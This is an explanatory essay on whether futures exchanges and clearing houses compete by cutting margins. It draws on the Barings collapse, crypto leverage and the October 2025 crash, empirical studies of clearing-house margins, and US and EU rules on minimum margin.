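Barings, a British merchant bank, was one of the customers that moved. Its traders in Japan bought and sold Nikkei futures in Osaka until the exchange tightened its restrictions. Trading in Singapore was then easier and cheaper, so they asked Nick Leeson, who ran the bank's futures office there, to carry out their trades. Brown and Steenbeek take this account in *Doubling* from the official report by inspectors for Singapore's finance ministry. The account supports the view that tighter rules drove business away, but it refers to Osaka's restrictions in general, not specifically to margin.

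Leeson used his position to make huge unauthorised bets on the Nikkei, and increased them as prices fell. By the time Barings failed in February 1995, he had lost $1.4 billion.

Singapore's margin was by then 625,000 yen per contract, according to The Independent's *Road to ruin paved by £220m trading on own account*. Each contract was worth 500 yen times the index, which stood near 17,500, so the margin was about 7%. Bongartz gives Osaka's margin as 30%, so the same bet needed about four times as much collateral there. He argues that this large margin let Osaka comfortably cover the losses on Barings' positions without asking its members for money. Foreign firms had long criticised the 30% requirement as excessive.

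The collapse is weaker evidence on whether a higher margin in Singapore would have stopped Leeson. He had staff enter fictitious trades at the end of the day, which made his positions look smaller and reduced the exchange's margin calls. SIMEX still noticed a $100 million shortfall in margin and asked Barings about it on 5 January, according to The Independent's *Bank's report on Barings to slate senior managers*. But head office in London kept sending money, and by the end it had provided the Singapore office with twice the bank's capital. The UK's official inquiry blamed an almost total failure of risk controls inside Barings, according to the summary in the Reserve Bank of Australia's *Implications of the Barings Collapse for Bank Supervisors* (1995).

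### Crypto exchanges and 100 times leverage

Osaka raised its margin for reasons that had little to do with competition. Crypto exchanges have competed on margin quite openly, and many of them faced no binding legal minimum. They advertise it as leverage, the size of a position divided by the collateral behind it:

margin = 1 / leverage

At 125 times leverage, the margin is 0.8%. A trader can hold a $12,500 position with $100 of collateral, and a price move of 0.8% in the wrong direction wipes out the $100.

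Most of this trading is in perpetual futures, which never expire. Regular payments between buyers and sellers keep their price close to that of the cryptocurrency. The exchange BitMEX launched the first in 2016, and its chief executive later said of Bitcoin that "it's a hell of a lot more fun at 100 times leverage". By 2021, leverage that high was not uncommon on unregulated exchanges, while regulated markets for traditional assets rarely allowed more than 5 to 10 times, according to *Fragmentation, Price Formation, and Cross-Impact in Bitcoin Markets* (2021).

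Crypto exchanges can offer such thin margins partly because they close losing positions quickly and automatically, ideally while some collateral remains, instead of calling for more collateral as a clearing house does. Suppose a trader puts up $1,000 to buy $10,000 of Bitcoin futures. A 10% fall would use up the collateral, so the exchange starts selling after a 9% fall. If the price has fallen 12% by the time the exchange can sell, the loss is $1,200 and the exchange is $200 short.

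In July 2021, two of the largest exchanges reduced their maximum leverage within a week of each other. Binance went from 125 times to 20, and FTX from 101 to 20, according to Bloomberg's *Crypto Exchanges FTX, Binance Limit Traders to 20 Times Leverage* (2021). This raised the minimum margin from 0.8% at Binance and about 1% at FTX to 5% at both. Binance started with new customers on 19 July and planned to extend the limit to existing ones over the following weeks. Both companies cited consumer protection. They were also under pressure from regulators, including those in Hong Kong and Ontario, according to Forkast's *Binance and FTX slash leverage limit from 100x to 20x*.

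Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran FTX, said that the cut in maximum leverage would affect a "tiny fraction" of activity. He said that average leverage on the exchange was about 2 times and that high leverage accounted for far less than 1% of volume. These are one executive's claims, and his company turned out in 2022 to have misused its customers' collateral. If he was right, FTX gave up very little business by raising its minimum margin fivefold.

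*Liquidation, Leverage and Optimal Margin in Bitcoin Futures Markets*, a 2021 study of BitMEX, found that traders whose positions the exchange closed by force had used leverage of 58 to 60 times on average. Highly leveraged positions are the first to run out of collateral, so they will be heavily overrepresented among forced closures. Both this average and his figure can therefore be true if most customers are cautious and a small group is not. The study estimated that traders who accept a 1% daily chance of a margin call should use no more than 3 times leverage when betting on a rise, or 5 times when betting on a fall.

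The restraint of 2021 did not spread to the whole industry. *Autodeleveraging* (Chitra, 2025) reports that some exchanges were offering leverage of up to 125 times in 2025, compared with roughly 10 to 15 times for index futures in Chicago. Hyperliquid, a fast-growing newcomer, allowed 40 times without checking customers' identities, and its rival Aster advertised 1,001 times on Bitcoin. *Over $19 Billion Liquidated in Crypto Market* (Global Trade Magazine, 2025) quotes an executive at the venture capital firm CMT Digital as saying, "Margin competition is driving systematic risk." He complained that exchanges were lowering collateral ratios and accepting collateral whose value might fall together with the positions it backed.

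By late 2026, the offers still varied enormously:

| Offer | Maximum leverage | Minimum margin |
|---|---|---|
| Crypto.com, regulated US futures | 5 times | 20% |
| Coinbase, regulated Canadian futures | 10 times | 10% |
| Polymarket, futures for traders outside the US | 20 times | 5% |
| Bybit, contracts on share prices, first $100 of exposure | 100 times | 1% |

The figures come from bloomingbit's *Crypto.com Launches US Crypto Perpetual Futures With Up to 5x Leverage* (2026), CoinGape's *Coinbase Becomes First Major Regulated Exchange to Offer Crypto Perpetuals in Canada* (2026) and *Polymarket Launches Perpetual Futures Trading With Up to 20x Leverage* (2026), and LeapRate's *Bybit limits 100x stock CFD leverage to $100* (2026). Bybit's offer is the oddest because, since December 2026, it has limited positions at 100 times leverage to $100, which takes only $1 of collateral. Larger positions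 require proportionally more collateral. Bybit can still advertise 100 times leverage, but the offer carries almost no risk.

### The crash of 10 October 2025

On 10 October 2025, a threat of 100% US tariffs on Chinese goods caused crypto prices to plunge. According to FTI Consulting's *The Crypto Crash of October 2025* (2025), exchanges closed more than $19 billion of leveraged positions in about a day, the largest such event on record. The data company Amberdata counted $9.89 billion in 14 hours, 70% of it in 40 minutes. Both figures measure the size of the closed positions. Traders' own losses were smaller, because they had put up only part of that amount as collateral.

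Most exchanges keep an insurance fund to cover the shortfall when they close a position too late. If the fund runs out, they close the positions of traders on the winning side, which is called automatic deleveraging. They usually rank these traders by percentage profit multiplied by leverage and start at the top. A trader with a 20% profit at 20 times leverage would score 4 and lose the position before one with a 50% profit at 2 times leverage, who would score 1. Several major exchanges used automatic deleveraging on 10 and 11 October, according to *Risk-Based Auto-Deleveraging* (2026).

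Automatic deleveraging can hurt traders who were trying to be careful. For example, a trader might own $1 million of a cryptocurrency and bet on a fall in its price to protect against losses. As the price drops, gains on the bet offset losses on the cryptocurrency. If the exchange closes the bet halfway through the drop, the trader still owns the cryptocurrency but has no protection against further losses. FTI Consulting reports that some of the best-hedged traders lost their protection this way.

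Chitra used Hyperliquid's public trades to reconstruct how the exchange closed $2.1 billion of positions in 12 minutes through automatic deleveraging. By his estimate, the exchange took $45 million to $51.7 million more from winning traders than it needed to cover the shortfall. He compares the mechanism to the last stages of a clearing house's waterfall, but a crypto exchange can pass losses to any winning customer, not only to members. In the two-exchange game, such an exchange bears only a small share of the loss from a thin margin, so it has a strong incentive to cut margin unless its customers leave.

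Some customers may have left Hyperliquid. By the end of November, it had lost nearly half of its open interest, the total value of traders' open positions, while Chitra reports that Binance and another rival, Lighter, had recovered. Many commentators blamed Hyperliquid's aggressive deleveraging. This contrast is somewhat uncertain because FTI Consulting found that in late December, open interest in the market was still more than 40% below its October peak.

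Low margins' role in causing the crash is disputed, but they left many traders exposed to a sudden fall. FTI Consulting describes parts of the market as effectively running at 20 to 50 times leverage, at which a 2% to 5% price move against a trader uses up the collateral. Forced sales can then push prices down further and trigger more forced sales.

Garcia Seuma (2026), in *Measuring the engine of a liquidation cascade*, used public trading records from one exchange to measure the strength of this chain reaction. He estimated a branching ratio, which is roughly how much further forced selling each unit of forced selling sets off, of 0.1 to 0.2. At a ratio of 1 or more, the process would sustain itself. At 0.2, an initial $100 of forced sales leads to another $20, then $4, and so on, for a total of $125. Most of the forced selling therefore came from the original shock and other pressures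 on prices rather than from earlier forced selling.

This counts against the idea that low margins alone turned a small shock into a crash. Low margins may still have done harm, because margin levels also determine how many traders run out of collateral in the first place. A 10% fall wipes out a position at 20 times leverage but not one at 5 times. The evidence is also narrow, because the trading records in *Measuring the engine of a liquidation cascade* begin in May 2025 and allow a direct measurement of only the October crash.

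Disappearing buyers were probably a major cause. According to *Slippage-at-Risk (SaR)* (2026), the effective number of market makers (firms that stand ready to buy and sell at any time) behind the average token fell from 8.7 to 2.8 in three hours, in a count that gives more weight to larger firms. FTI Consulting reports that the volume of Bitcoin orders at the best available prices shrank by more than 90% on important exchanges. With so few buyers left, even modest sales could move prices a long way. Galaxy, a crypto investment firm, argues that prices fell so sharply that exchanges closed even modestly leveraged positions, and that the event did not necessarily show excessive leverage across the system. According to Jaupi's *Crypto Derivatives Market Reset After Oct. 10 Crash*, BitMEX likewise blamed the way exchanges handled the crash, including a feedback loop from automatic deleveraging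 that hurt market makers. BitMEX built its business on high leverage, so it has an obvious interest in that conclusion.

Some of the damage came from how Binance valued collateral, a part of its margin rules that traders could not see by comparing exchanges' advertised maximum leverage. Traders on Binance could use USDe, a digital token designed to be worth one dollar, as collateral. During the crash, USDe fell to around 65 cents on Binance but stayed much closer to a dollar elsewhere. Binance valued the collateral at its own price, so an account with $1,000 of USDe suddenly had about $650, and thousands of accounts fell below their required margin.

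Outsiders also can't check how much leverage traders were using on Binance that day. The exchange has stopped publishing records of individual forced closures, so *Where does the criticality live?* (2026) relies on indirect measures. After the crash, several large exchanges lowered their maximum leverage on some contracts and valued fragile collateral more strictly, according to FTI Consulting.

### How strongly traders respond

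Traders respond to the total cost and convenience of trading, and margin is only part of that. Volume in Osaka fell 43% as the margin more than tripled, commissions doubled, the ministry discouraged trading and the market repeatedly stalled, so the effect of margin alone was probably much smaller. More than half of the trading stayed, even though Singapore offered nearly the same contract at a much lower margin.

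Hyperliquid also seems to have attracted customers for reasons other than low margin. It helped decentralised exchanges, which let customers trade without handing over custody of their money, grow from about 1% of perpetual futures trading in 2024 to over 8% in 2025. Yet its maximum leverage of 40 times was well below what some established exchanges offered. Its customers may have cared more about avoiding identity checks or being able to see what happened to their collateral.

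FTX and Binance cut their leverage limits at almost the same time in July 2021, so traders had less reason to switch from one to the other. The cuts therefore don't show how much business a crypto exchange loses when it alone raises its margin.

Minimum margin matters most to traders who would post less if they could. In Osaka, that could include any arbitrageur with a large position and a thin profit. On FTX, this group was very small, if the exchange's figures were right. An exchange that asks for less margin than its rivals can therefore expect to attract mainly customers who want the largest positions for their collateral. These customers bring in more fees than their deposits would suggest, but they are also the most likely to leave losses for others to pay.

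## Do clearing houses cut margins to win business?

A clearing house may want to attract traders who choose an exchange for its low margins, even if only some traders do. It is hard to tell whether it cuts margins for that reason, because margins mostly follow volatility. Hedegaard (2014), in *Causes and Consequences of Margin Levels in Futures Markets*, obtained the margins on 16 commodity futures from 2000 to 2011 through a freedom of information request and found that CME Group, the large Chicago exchange company, had set them systematically according to volatility. Researchers therefore have to look for signs of competition in the variation in margins that volatility doesn't explain.

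### CME and its rival ICE

Abruzzo and Park (2014), in *An Empirical Analysis of Futures Margin Changes*, studied CME's margins on a range of futures. After controlling for volatility and other influences, they found that the gap between CME's margins and those of its main competitor, Intercontinental Exchange (ICE), helped explain when CME changed its own. They call this "some evidence" and conclude that competition "may be factored into margin setting".

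The cautious wording is justified, because the gap between two clearing houses' margins could predict how those margins change even without competition. Suppose a contract needs a margin of 4,500, but one clearing house requires 5,000 and the other 4,000. If each corrects its own mistake without looking at the other, the first will lower its margin and the second will raise it, as the gap would predict.

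A clearing house might also follow its rival out of prudence. If ICE raises a margin because its analysts expect trouble, CME may treat the increase as a warning and raise its own. A volatility estimate based on past prices would miss that warning. The journal version of *An Empirical Analysis of Futures Margin Changes* tries three weightings of past data and finds that a decay factor of 0.98 gives the strongest statistical result.

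Abruzzo and Park also found that CME raised margins quickly when volatility jumped but did not lower them immediately when it fell. An exchange trying to attract business with low margins would probably have raised them slowly and cut them quickly.

### 1.1 million portfolio records from Europe

*Empirical analysis of collateral at central counterparties* (Grothe, Pancost and Tompaidis, 2021) used much more detailed data, from the reports that EU law requires on derivatives trades and collateral. The data included 1,100,475 records from 2019 and 2020, each covering one clearing member's portfolio on one day.

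Grothe and colleagues reasoned that a clearing house competing on margin would offer a discount to members who already do a lot of business with other clearing houses. They tested whether a member's margin at one clearing house depended on how much it had posted at others, controlling for the portfolio's size, its value, the next day's change in value and market conditions. Members with more margin elsewhere had to post more. The coefficient was 0.151, with both amounts in logarithms, so doubling the margin posted elsewhere is associated with about 11% more margin at the clearing house in question. The researchers reject the race-to-the-bottom hypothesis on this evidence.

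Their results for individual clearing houses, which they had to keep anonymous, are less conclusive. The table converts each coefficient into the effect of doubling a member's margin elsewhere. The 95% ranges are calculated from the published coefficients and t-statistics.

| Clearing house | Coefficient | Estimated change in margin | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.012 | −1% | −6% to +5% |
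| B | 0.104 | +7% | +4% to +11% |
| C | 0.121 | +9% | +4% to +14% |
| D | −0.072 | −5% | −16% to +8% |
| E | 0.061 | +4% | −7% to +16% |

Grothe and colleagues argue that they can rule out a race to the bottom even at individual clearing houses, because the effect is never negative. But the estimates for A and D are negative, though not significantly so, and the data for D are compatible with a sizeable discount.

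The overall positive result may not reflect a deliberate surcharge either. The test compares each portfolio with itself at different times, so it picks up anything that raises a member's margins at several clearing houses at once, as the pandemic did. The main test controls for stock market volatility, interest rates and exchange rates, but in a separate analysis Grothe and colleagues found that margins rose by close to 20% from March to April 2020 even after controlling for such factors. A general rise like this could produce a positive coefficient even if no clearing house considered what its members held elsewhere. Regulatory guidelines in fact suggest that a portfolio's margin should depend on the portfolio and not on who holds it.

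A bigger problem is that the test can't detect a margin cut that applies to all members. Suppose the safe margin on a portfolio is 100. The test can find the discount if a clearing house asks for 85 from members who could leave and 100 from the rest, but not if it asks for 85 from everyone, because then there is no difference between members. A general cut is also the more natural way to compete, since a clearing house normally applies the same margin model to all its members.

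The measure of who could leave is also rough, because it counts margin at every other EU clearing house in the data, including those that clear different products. A bank with a lot of margin at a clearing house for interest rate swaps can't necessarily move its stock futures there. Most members used only one clearing house, so the test relies on 103 of more than 800 members.

Grothe and colleagues also tested how often members' portfolios breached their margins. Members with large positions elsewhere might be riskier, so a clearing house could charge them more and still not charge enough. Their portfolios would then breach their margins more often. The researchers found no clear evidence of this at any of the five clearing houses, and at one, these members were less likely to have breaches. This is useful evidence against hidden discounts, but it again compares some members with others.

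Overall, losses exceeded the required margin on 0.59% of portfolio-days, or 0.48% after counting the extra collateral that members had left with the clearing house. Both figures are below the 1% that 99% coverage allows, but they count losses over a single day, and many margins have to cover two days or more. If price changes followed a normal curve, a two-day margin at 99% would fall short on only about 0.05% of single days. Real prices make extreme moves more often than a normal curve predicts, so the 0.59% figure doesn't establish whether margins were too thin or generous.

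### Lower fees and a very cautious clearing house

Clearing houses can also compete on fees, and did so fiercely in European share trading. Zhu (2011), in *Is there a "race to the bottom" in central counterparties competition?*, studied three clearing houses after EU reforms had opened the market to new trading platforms. From January 2007, the incumbent, LCH.Clearnet SA, cut its average fee on Dutch shares from €0.65 to €0.05. Its new rival, EMCF, cut its fee from €0.28 to €0.05 in four steps between March and August 2008. Traders had also begun to split their business into smaller transactions, so the fee per euro traded fell by less. From January 2009 to September 2010, EMCF's market share rose from 19% to 29%, while LCH.Clearnet SA's fell from 22% to 16%.

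Zhu found "no solid evidence" that this competition had weakened risk management. But she relied largely on press releases, rulebooks and other published documents, and a rulebook may not show less cautious settings. She names the lack of a complete dataset as a major limitation.

The result also may not apply to futures. A clearing house for shares guarantees a trade only for the few days until the buyer pays and the seller delivers, so margin ties up money for less time and customers have more reason to care about fees. Clearing houses may have cut fees instead of margins for a while, but once the fee was down to €0.05, they had little room to cut it further.

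The strongest evidence of caution comes from credit default swaps. *The Collateral Rule* (Capponi, Cheng and colleagues) examined ICE Clear Credit, the largest clearing house for these contracts, from May 2014 to April 2016. The clearing house's stated aim was broadly to cover five days of losses with 99% confidence. The paper compared the margin on the main accounts that members used for their own trading with the change in each portfolio's value over the next five days. At 99% coverage, losses should have exceeded the margin in about 66 of the 6,656 observations. They never did, and the worst loss used only about 30% of the margin.

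The count of breaches is weaker evidence of ample margins than it seems, because the five-day periods overlap. Two years contain only about 100 separate five-day periods, so an account with exactly 99% coverage would have had roughly a one in three chance of no breach. The size of the losses is better evidence, since about 14% of the margin members posted would have been enough for 99% coverage in this sample.

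Those two years were fairly calm, so Capponi and colleagues also applied price changes since 2004, including those during the financial crisis, to the same portfolios. Losses exceeded the margin in 3,456 of about 22 million combinations, or 0.016%, and the worst loss was 2.7 times the margin. The margins were still far above the stated standard. Their 2022 published version attributes this caution to disagreement about how bad extreme events could be.

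This is still weak evidence about competition, because ICE Clear Credit had little need to undercut anyone. It handled 60% of the US market for cleared credit default swaps, and together with ICE's European clearing house it had more than 90% of the business in the regulator's database. Its caution counts against Santos and Scheinkman's prediction that a monopolist would ask for no margin, but it can't show what a clearing house does when a serious rival appears.

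### An exchange advertises its low margins

The European Energy Exchange (EEX) once advertised that its margins were lower than those of three rivals, according to Energy Risk's *EEX futures contract triggers margining spat*. Competing clearing houses objected that such advertising could encourage a race to the bottom, and a senior source at one exchange told the magazine that "margins should not be used as a marketing tool."

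EEX evidently believed that low margins would attract customers. This belief is stronger evidence of a motive than a statistical link between two companies' margins, but it does not show that EEX's margins were too low. A clearing house can safely set lower margins than its rivals if its members' positions offset one another, or if the rivals' margins are higher than necessary. The critics also stood to lose business to EEX.

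Later events give them some support. When war with Iran disrupted energy markets in 2026, EEX's largest single-day margin increase was 105%, bigger than any at CME or ICE, according to Energy Risk's *In Iran war, VAR models ease cliff effect*, which uses data from the analytics firm OpenGamma. *Commodity CCPs buck trend with IM breaches in Q1*, from the trade publication Risk.net, reports that EEX's clearing house, European Commodity Clearing, was also among the few where margin breaches surged in the first quarter.

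But ICE Clear Europe, which also clears energy contracts, had a surge too. The jump in EEX's margins also has a technical explanation. ECC (2026) confirms that EEX's clearing house was still using SPAN, an older margin method, while it prepared a replacement. CME and ICE had moved to newer models, which appear from OpenGamma's data to make sudden margin changes smaller.

### The Nikkei margin jump of March 2020

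In 2020 the argument again centred on the Nikkei 225 future, over which Osaka and Singapore had competed in the 1990s. The Japan Securities Clearing Corporation (JSCC) now cleared the Japanese contract, and similar ones traded in Singapore and Chicago. Risk.net's *Clearing house of the year* (2021) reports that JSCC raised its margin from 3.4% on 28 February to 8.5% on 26 March, as share prices crashed at the start of the pandemic. This was a larger increase than at the other exchanges, and much of it came within days. Risk.net's *Asia CCPs forced to hike margins rapidly during equities rout* reports that dealers said such jumps vindicated their long-held concern that exchanges compete on margin for benchmark contracts.

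Some increase was normal. Clarus' *Swaps Data* (2020) reports that total initial margin at futures clearing houses rose by between 20% and 100% in the first quarter of 2020, though those totals also depend on how many positions traders held. JSCC's margin on this contract rose by 150%.

Two settings in JSCC's model help to explain this. The model assumed that JSCC could close a defaulter's positions in one day, and it calculated margin from only one year of prices. The one-day assumption made the margin low. By the square-root rule, a two-day assumption would have made the margin 4.8% instead of 3.4% before the jump and 12% instead of 8.5% after it, which is still an increase of 150%. The short price history is the more likely reason for the size of the jump. After a calm year, the data contained no earlier period of stress, so the few weeks of the crash weighed heavily in it.

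JSCC may have chosen these settings to keep up with Singapore and Chicago, but some of the smaller Japanese firms among its more than 100 members were also content with low margins. The big international banks wanted higher ones, and a senior executive at one of them called the Nikkei contract "woefully under-margined". These banks have an interest in higher margins because they would help to cover the losses if a smaller member failed. Their complaint is still credible, since higher margins cost them money too.

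JSCC's response is hard to reconcile with a strong race to the bottom. It was already overhauling its margin rules in January 2020, before the crash. In July it moved to a two-day liquidation period and a five-year price history, and JSCC's *The amount of the Initial Margin on financial derivatives will be raised* (2020) announced step-by-step increases in initial margin from 27 July. If fear of losing business had kept its margins down, it did not prevent these increases.

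A clearing house can also be slow to raise margins when nothing suggests that competition is the reason. Dutch gas futures on ICE nearly doubled in price in September 2021. Two large clearing banks told Risk.net that ICE had ignored their calls for higher margins, according to *Energy vol puts spotlight on Ice's TTF futures margin*. On 5 October the November contract rose by €19.30, more than its margin of €16.50, and ICE kept that margin for another week. One bank had already raised its clients' margins by 20% to 50% on portfolios that bet in one direction, and another was already charging some clients triple the exchange's rate. An executive at a third firm thought the breach was a rare event that margin was not supposed to cover. None of them blamed a rival exchange. ICE may have misjudged the risk, or hesitated to demand more cash from energy companies already short of it.

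### Why the evidence conflicts, and how to settle it

The researchers and the banks may both be right, because they looked at different problems. Grothe and colleagues looked for favours to particular members, whereas the banks complained that a contract's margin was too low for everyone. JSCC could have treated every member alike and still collected too little margin from all of them. The banks also complained after a crash, when low margins are easiest to notice, while the statistical studies mostly average over ordinary days.

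Breaches, which are losses larger than the margin, could settle the question better than margin levels. They should become more common when a clearing house becomes less careful, but not when it lowers its margin in a calmer market. If price changes follow a normal distribution, cutting a 99% margin by 15% raises the breach rate from 1% of days to 2.4%, even if the clearing house treats all its members equally.

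A study could isolate the effect of competition by comparing breach rates on contracts offered by several clearing houses with those on contracts offered by only one. It would have to use the same test positions and liquidation period throughout, and record the size of each breach relative to the margin, since one very large breach may do more harm than ten small ones. If competition lowers margins, contracts offered by several clearing houses should have more or larger breaches, and the difference should grow after a new rival enters.

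One contract for one year would have too few breaches to detect a 15% cut in margins. Twenty contracts over two years provide about 10,000 contract-days, which should produce around 100 breaches at the full margin and 240 after the cut. If breaches were independent, chance alone would be very unlikely to produce that difference. But they aren't independent, because a crash can cause breaches in all twenty contracts on the same day. The study would therefore need several periods of stress, or many contracts that do not move together.

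Public figures are not enough to make this comparison. FIA's *CCP Tracker update* (2026), from the futures industry's trade association, lists the largest breach by any single member at each clearing service over the previous 12 months. In the year to March 2026, JSCC had the two largest, $863 million in Japanese government bonds and $542 million in index futures and options. ICE Clear Europe came third with $417.5 million. These amounts partly reflect the size of the members' positions. A $500 million breach is much less alarming on a margin of $10 billion than on one of $500 million.

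Regulators already have the records they would need to test whether clearing houses cut margins to compete. The EU data that Grothe and colleagues used come from reports on individual trades and show each portfolio's margin and its change in value the next day. A regulator could sort the contracts by whether another clearing house offers them. Ideally, it would follow the same contract before and after a rival arrives, because rivals tend to enter the largest and most liquid markets, where a defaulter's positions are easiest to sell. EMCF's arrival in share clearing would have been a good test case, but it nearly coincided with the 2008 financial crisis. Breaches would have risen during the crisis under any margin policy, so a fair test would also need shares that still had only one clearing house for comparison.

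## Do minimum margin rules hold when exchanges and countries compete?

Regulators set minimum margin rules, called margin floors, without waiting for proof that clearing houses cut margins to win business. When the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US futures, adopted minimum liquidation periods in 2011, one of its stated aims was to prevent "a potential race to the bottom". Traders and exchanges can try to get around a floor by relabelling a contract or trading it in another country, and a regulator may lower its own floor for fear of losing business abroad.

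### Floors on the calculation and floors on the amount

Most minimum standards for clearing houses apply to how they calculate margin. International principles that central banks and securities regulators published in 2012 call for a confidence level of at least 99%. EU and US rules require this, and the EU requires 99.5% for over-the-counter derivatives, which traders arrange privately instead of on an exchange. The CFTC's *Derivatives Clearing Organization General Provisions and Core Principles* (2011) also sets minimum liquidation periods in the US, and the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2016/822* (2016) sets them in the EU.

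| Contracts | Minimum confidence level | Minimum liquidation period |
|---|---|---|
| EU, over-the-counter derivatives | 99.5% | 5 days |
| EU, other contracts | 99% | 2 days, or 1 day for client accounts that meet certain conditions |
| US, futures and options | 99% | 1 day |
| US, swaps on farm products, energy and metals | 99% | 1 day |
| US, all other swaps | 99% | 5 days |

The UK kept the EU's minimum margin levels when it left. At the same volatility, the EU minimum is about 11% higher than the US minimum for an interest rate swap and, with the two-day period, 41% higher for a future.

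These floors let each clearing house estimate volatility itself, so it can still lower its margin by choosing data that give a lower estimate. The CFTC saw this freedom as an advantage because clearing houses could keep matching margins to risk.

Critics thought even these floors were too rigid. FIA and ISDA (2016), trade associations for the futures and derivatives industries, argued that regulators should not prescribe one standard for each element of the calculation. In *Statement of Dissent, Final Rulemaking On Derivatives Clearing Organizations*, CFTC commissioner O'Malia (2011) pointed out that clearing houses competing for interest rate and credit default swaps had already chosen five days voluntarily, so they were hardly in a race to the bottom. He thought the CFTC had better ways to detect one, such as back-testing margins itself.

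His first point is good evidence about 2011 but weaker evidence about the following years, when new rules forced many more traders to use clearing houses, including some who cared more about margin. As for his second point, back-testing can detect a volatility estimate that is too low, which a minimum liquidation period can't. But back-testing needs a record of price moves, and the CFTC worried that clearing houses had too little experience with financial swaps to judge how long closing them would take.

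A fixed percentage of a contract's value is a floor on the margin itself, so no choice of model can bring the margin below it. But it ignores differences in risk. For a share with a daily volatility of 1.5%, the formula in the first section gives a one-day margin of 3.5% at 99% confidence, and a floor of 15% is more than four times that. For a share with a daily volatility of 8%, the formula gives 18.6%, so the same floor is too low.

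### Stock futures tied to stock options

The US sets the minimum margin for security futures, futures on a single share or a narrow group of shares, as a fixed percentage. US law banned these futures until the Commodity Futures Modernization Act of 2000. By then, options exchanges offered a close substitute. An option gives its buyer the right to buy or sell something at a fixed price. A trader who buys the right to buy a share, and sells someone else the right to sell the trader that share at the same price and date, makes nearly the same gains and losses as the buyer of a future.

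Congress therefore tied the two margins together. Margin on security futures must be consistent with margin on comparable exchange-traded options, and no lower than the lowest margin on any of those options. These are the two main tests set out in *Customer Margin Rules Relating to Security Futures* (2020), by the CFTC and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US shares and the options on them. Representative John Dingell told the House that linking the margins would prevent dangerously low margins and keep stock futures from gaining an unfair advantage over options.

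In 2002, the seller of a typical stock option had to post 20% of the share's value on top of the price received for the option, so the two regulators set the minimum margin for security futures at 20%. This minimum applies to what brokers collect from their customers. A clearing house can collect less from its own members.

Margins on options changed from 2007, when a new system called portfolio margining let brokers group a customer's positions in the same share and calculate the total gain or loss at ten price changes between −15% and +15%. The largest loss became the margin. A customer who held only a $10,000 future would post $1,500. If the customer had also sold $6,000 of the shares short, a bet that their price would fall, the margin would be $600.

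The lowest margin on a comparable unhedged option was now 15%. The margin on most security futures stayed at 20%, because brokers held them in futures accounts, where no similar system existed. In 2008, OneChicago, the only US exchange that listed security futures, asked the regulators to lower it to 15%. The regulators agreed in November 2020, reasoning that a position with nothing to offset it carries the same risk in either kind of account, and that the law refers to the lowest margin on any comparable option, whatever account it is in.

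Two options exchange companies, Cboe and MIAX, objected that the change would favour futures, because an option seller still had to post 20% outside a portfolio margin account. Customers generally needed $100,000 to $500,000 to open such an account, and their brokers had to follow stricter risk procedures. The complaint is reasonable because a small customer would now need less collateral for a future than for the equivalent options, although the regulators could answer that large customers had access to 15% for both products.

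OneChicago wanted to go much further and set margins with a risk model, as clearing houses do. It estimated that the cut to 15% would have reduced the margin on its contracts from $540 million to $410 million in the year to August 2019, while a model would have reduced it to $210 million. It argued that the law required equal protection rather than equal percentages, and that security futures were safer because traders settle their gains and losses every day. The regulators replied that margin accounts for options also reflect daily price changes, and that a model could put the margin on futures below 15%, which the law forbids.

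The tie kept security futures from undercutting options on margin, but it is a relative floor, so it can fall when margins on options fall. It also worked slowly. The options exchanges could cut margin with the SEC's approval, while OneChicago waited twelve years for the matching cut.

The tie also did not cover every substitute. OneChicago reported that 92% of the security futures traded there required more margin than the clearing house set for comparable equity swaps, and that this encouraged traders to go elsewhere. The exchange stopped trading in September 2020, two months before the regulators lowered the floor. It is hard to know how much the margin requirement contributed to the closure. Customers could already get a 15% requirement by moving their security futures to portfolio margin accounts, but the vast majority did not, which OneChicago blamed on operational problems at securities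 firms.

### Two days net or one day gross

The EU and the US argued for more than three years over rules for clearing houses before settling in 2016. For futures, the EU required margin to cover two days of price changes, and the US required only one. The two periods applied to different amounts, so the US rule was not necessarily weaker.

A clearing member often holds many clients' positions in one account at the clearing house. Under net margining, one client's bet on a rise offsets another's bet on a fall, and the clearing house collects margin only on the difference. Under gross margining, it collects margin on each client's position. The EU allowed net margining for clients, whereas the US required gross margining.

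Suppose one client has bought 60 contracts and another has sold 40, so their gross position is 100 contracts and their net position is 20. The margin per contract is 100 for one day and, by the square-root rule, 141 for two days.

| | Two days, net | One day, gross |
|---|---|---|
| Clients pay the member | 14,100 | 10,000 |
| The clearing house receives | 2,820 | 10,000 |
| The member keeps | 11,280 | 0 |

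With the one-day gross method, the clients pay 29% less and the clearing house holds over three times as much. It holds more whenever the net position is below 1/√2 (about 71%) of the gross position, which is true unless more than about 85% of the clients' contracts are on the same side of the market. If both clients had bought, the clearing house would hold 10,000 instead of 14,100.

ESMA's *Review of Article 26 of RTS No 153/2013 with respect to MPOR* (2015), a consultation paper from the EU's securities regulator, argued that if a member fails, margin kept by that member protects neither the clearing house nor the clients who paid it. Margin at the clearing house also makes it easier to move the clients to another member. But the one-day method leaves less margin in the system as a whole. The member has less margin to cover its losses if a client defaults, and the clearing house has less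 time to deal with a failed member.

The dispute arose because US clearing houses needed EU recognition to go on serving European firms under US rules. Recognition would also spare European banks higher capital costs. In the CFTC and European Commission's *Common approach for transatlantic CCPs* (2016), the EU offered recognition to US clearing houses whose own rules ensured that they would:

- collect enough margin to cover two days on members' own positions in exchange-traded derivatives;
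- include measures against procyclicality in their margin models;
- hold enough resources to survive the default of the two members that could cause the largest losses.

These conditions did not apply to US farm contracts traded and cleared domestically, which have few links to the rest of the financial system. US clearing houses could also keep the one-day gross method for clients. Giancarlo (2016), in *Statement of Commissioner J. Christopher Giancarlo on European Union Determination*, welcomed the deal because it avoided "unacceptable changes to four decades of U.S. clearinghouse margin policy".

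After the agreement, a US clearing house could compete with European ones for the same business, and ESMA had calculated that the European clearing houses' clients would have to post 41% more margin than its clients. After the consultation, ESMA warned in *Review of Article 26 of RTS No 153/2013 with respect to MPOR* (2016) of regulatory arbitrage (moving business to wherever the rules are lighter) and of lost market share for European clearing houses. It proposed letting European clearing houses also use the one-day gross method, and the European Commission adopted the change in April 2016.

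The change came with conditions. The clearing house has to know who each client is, calculate each client's margin separately, collect the full sum and recalculate its exposure at least once an hour. Some clearing houses assign new trades to individual clients only at the end of the day, so positions may still cancel out until then. These clearing houses have to collect more margin within an hour if the requirement exceeds 110% of the collateral they hold, unless the amount is trivial. ESMA originally suggested a threshold of 120%.

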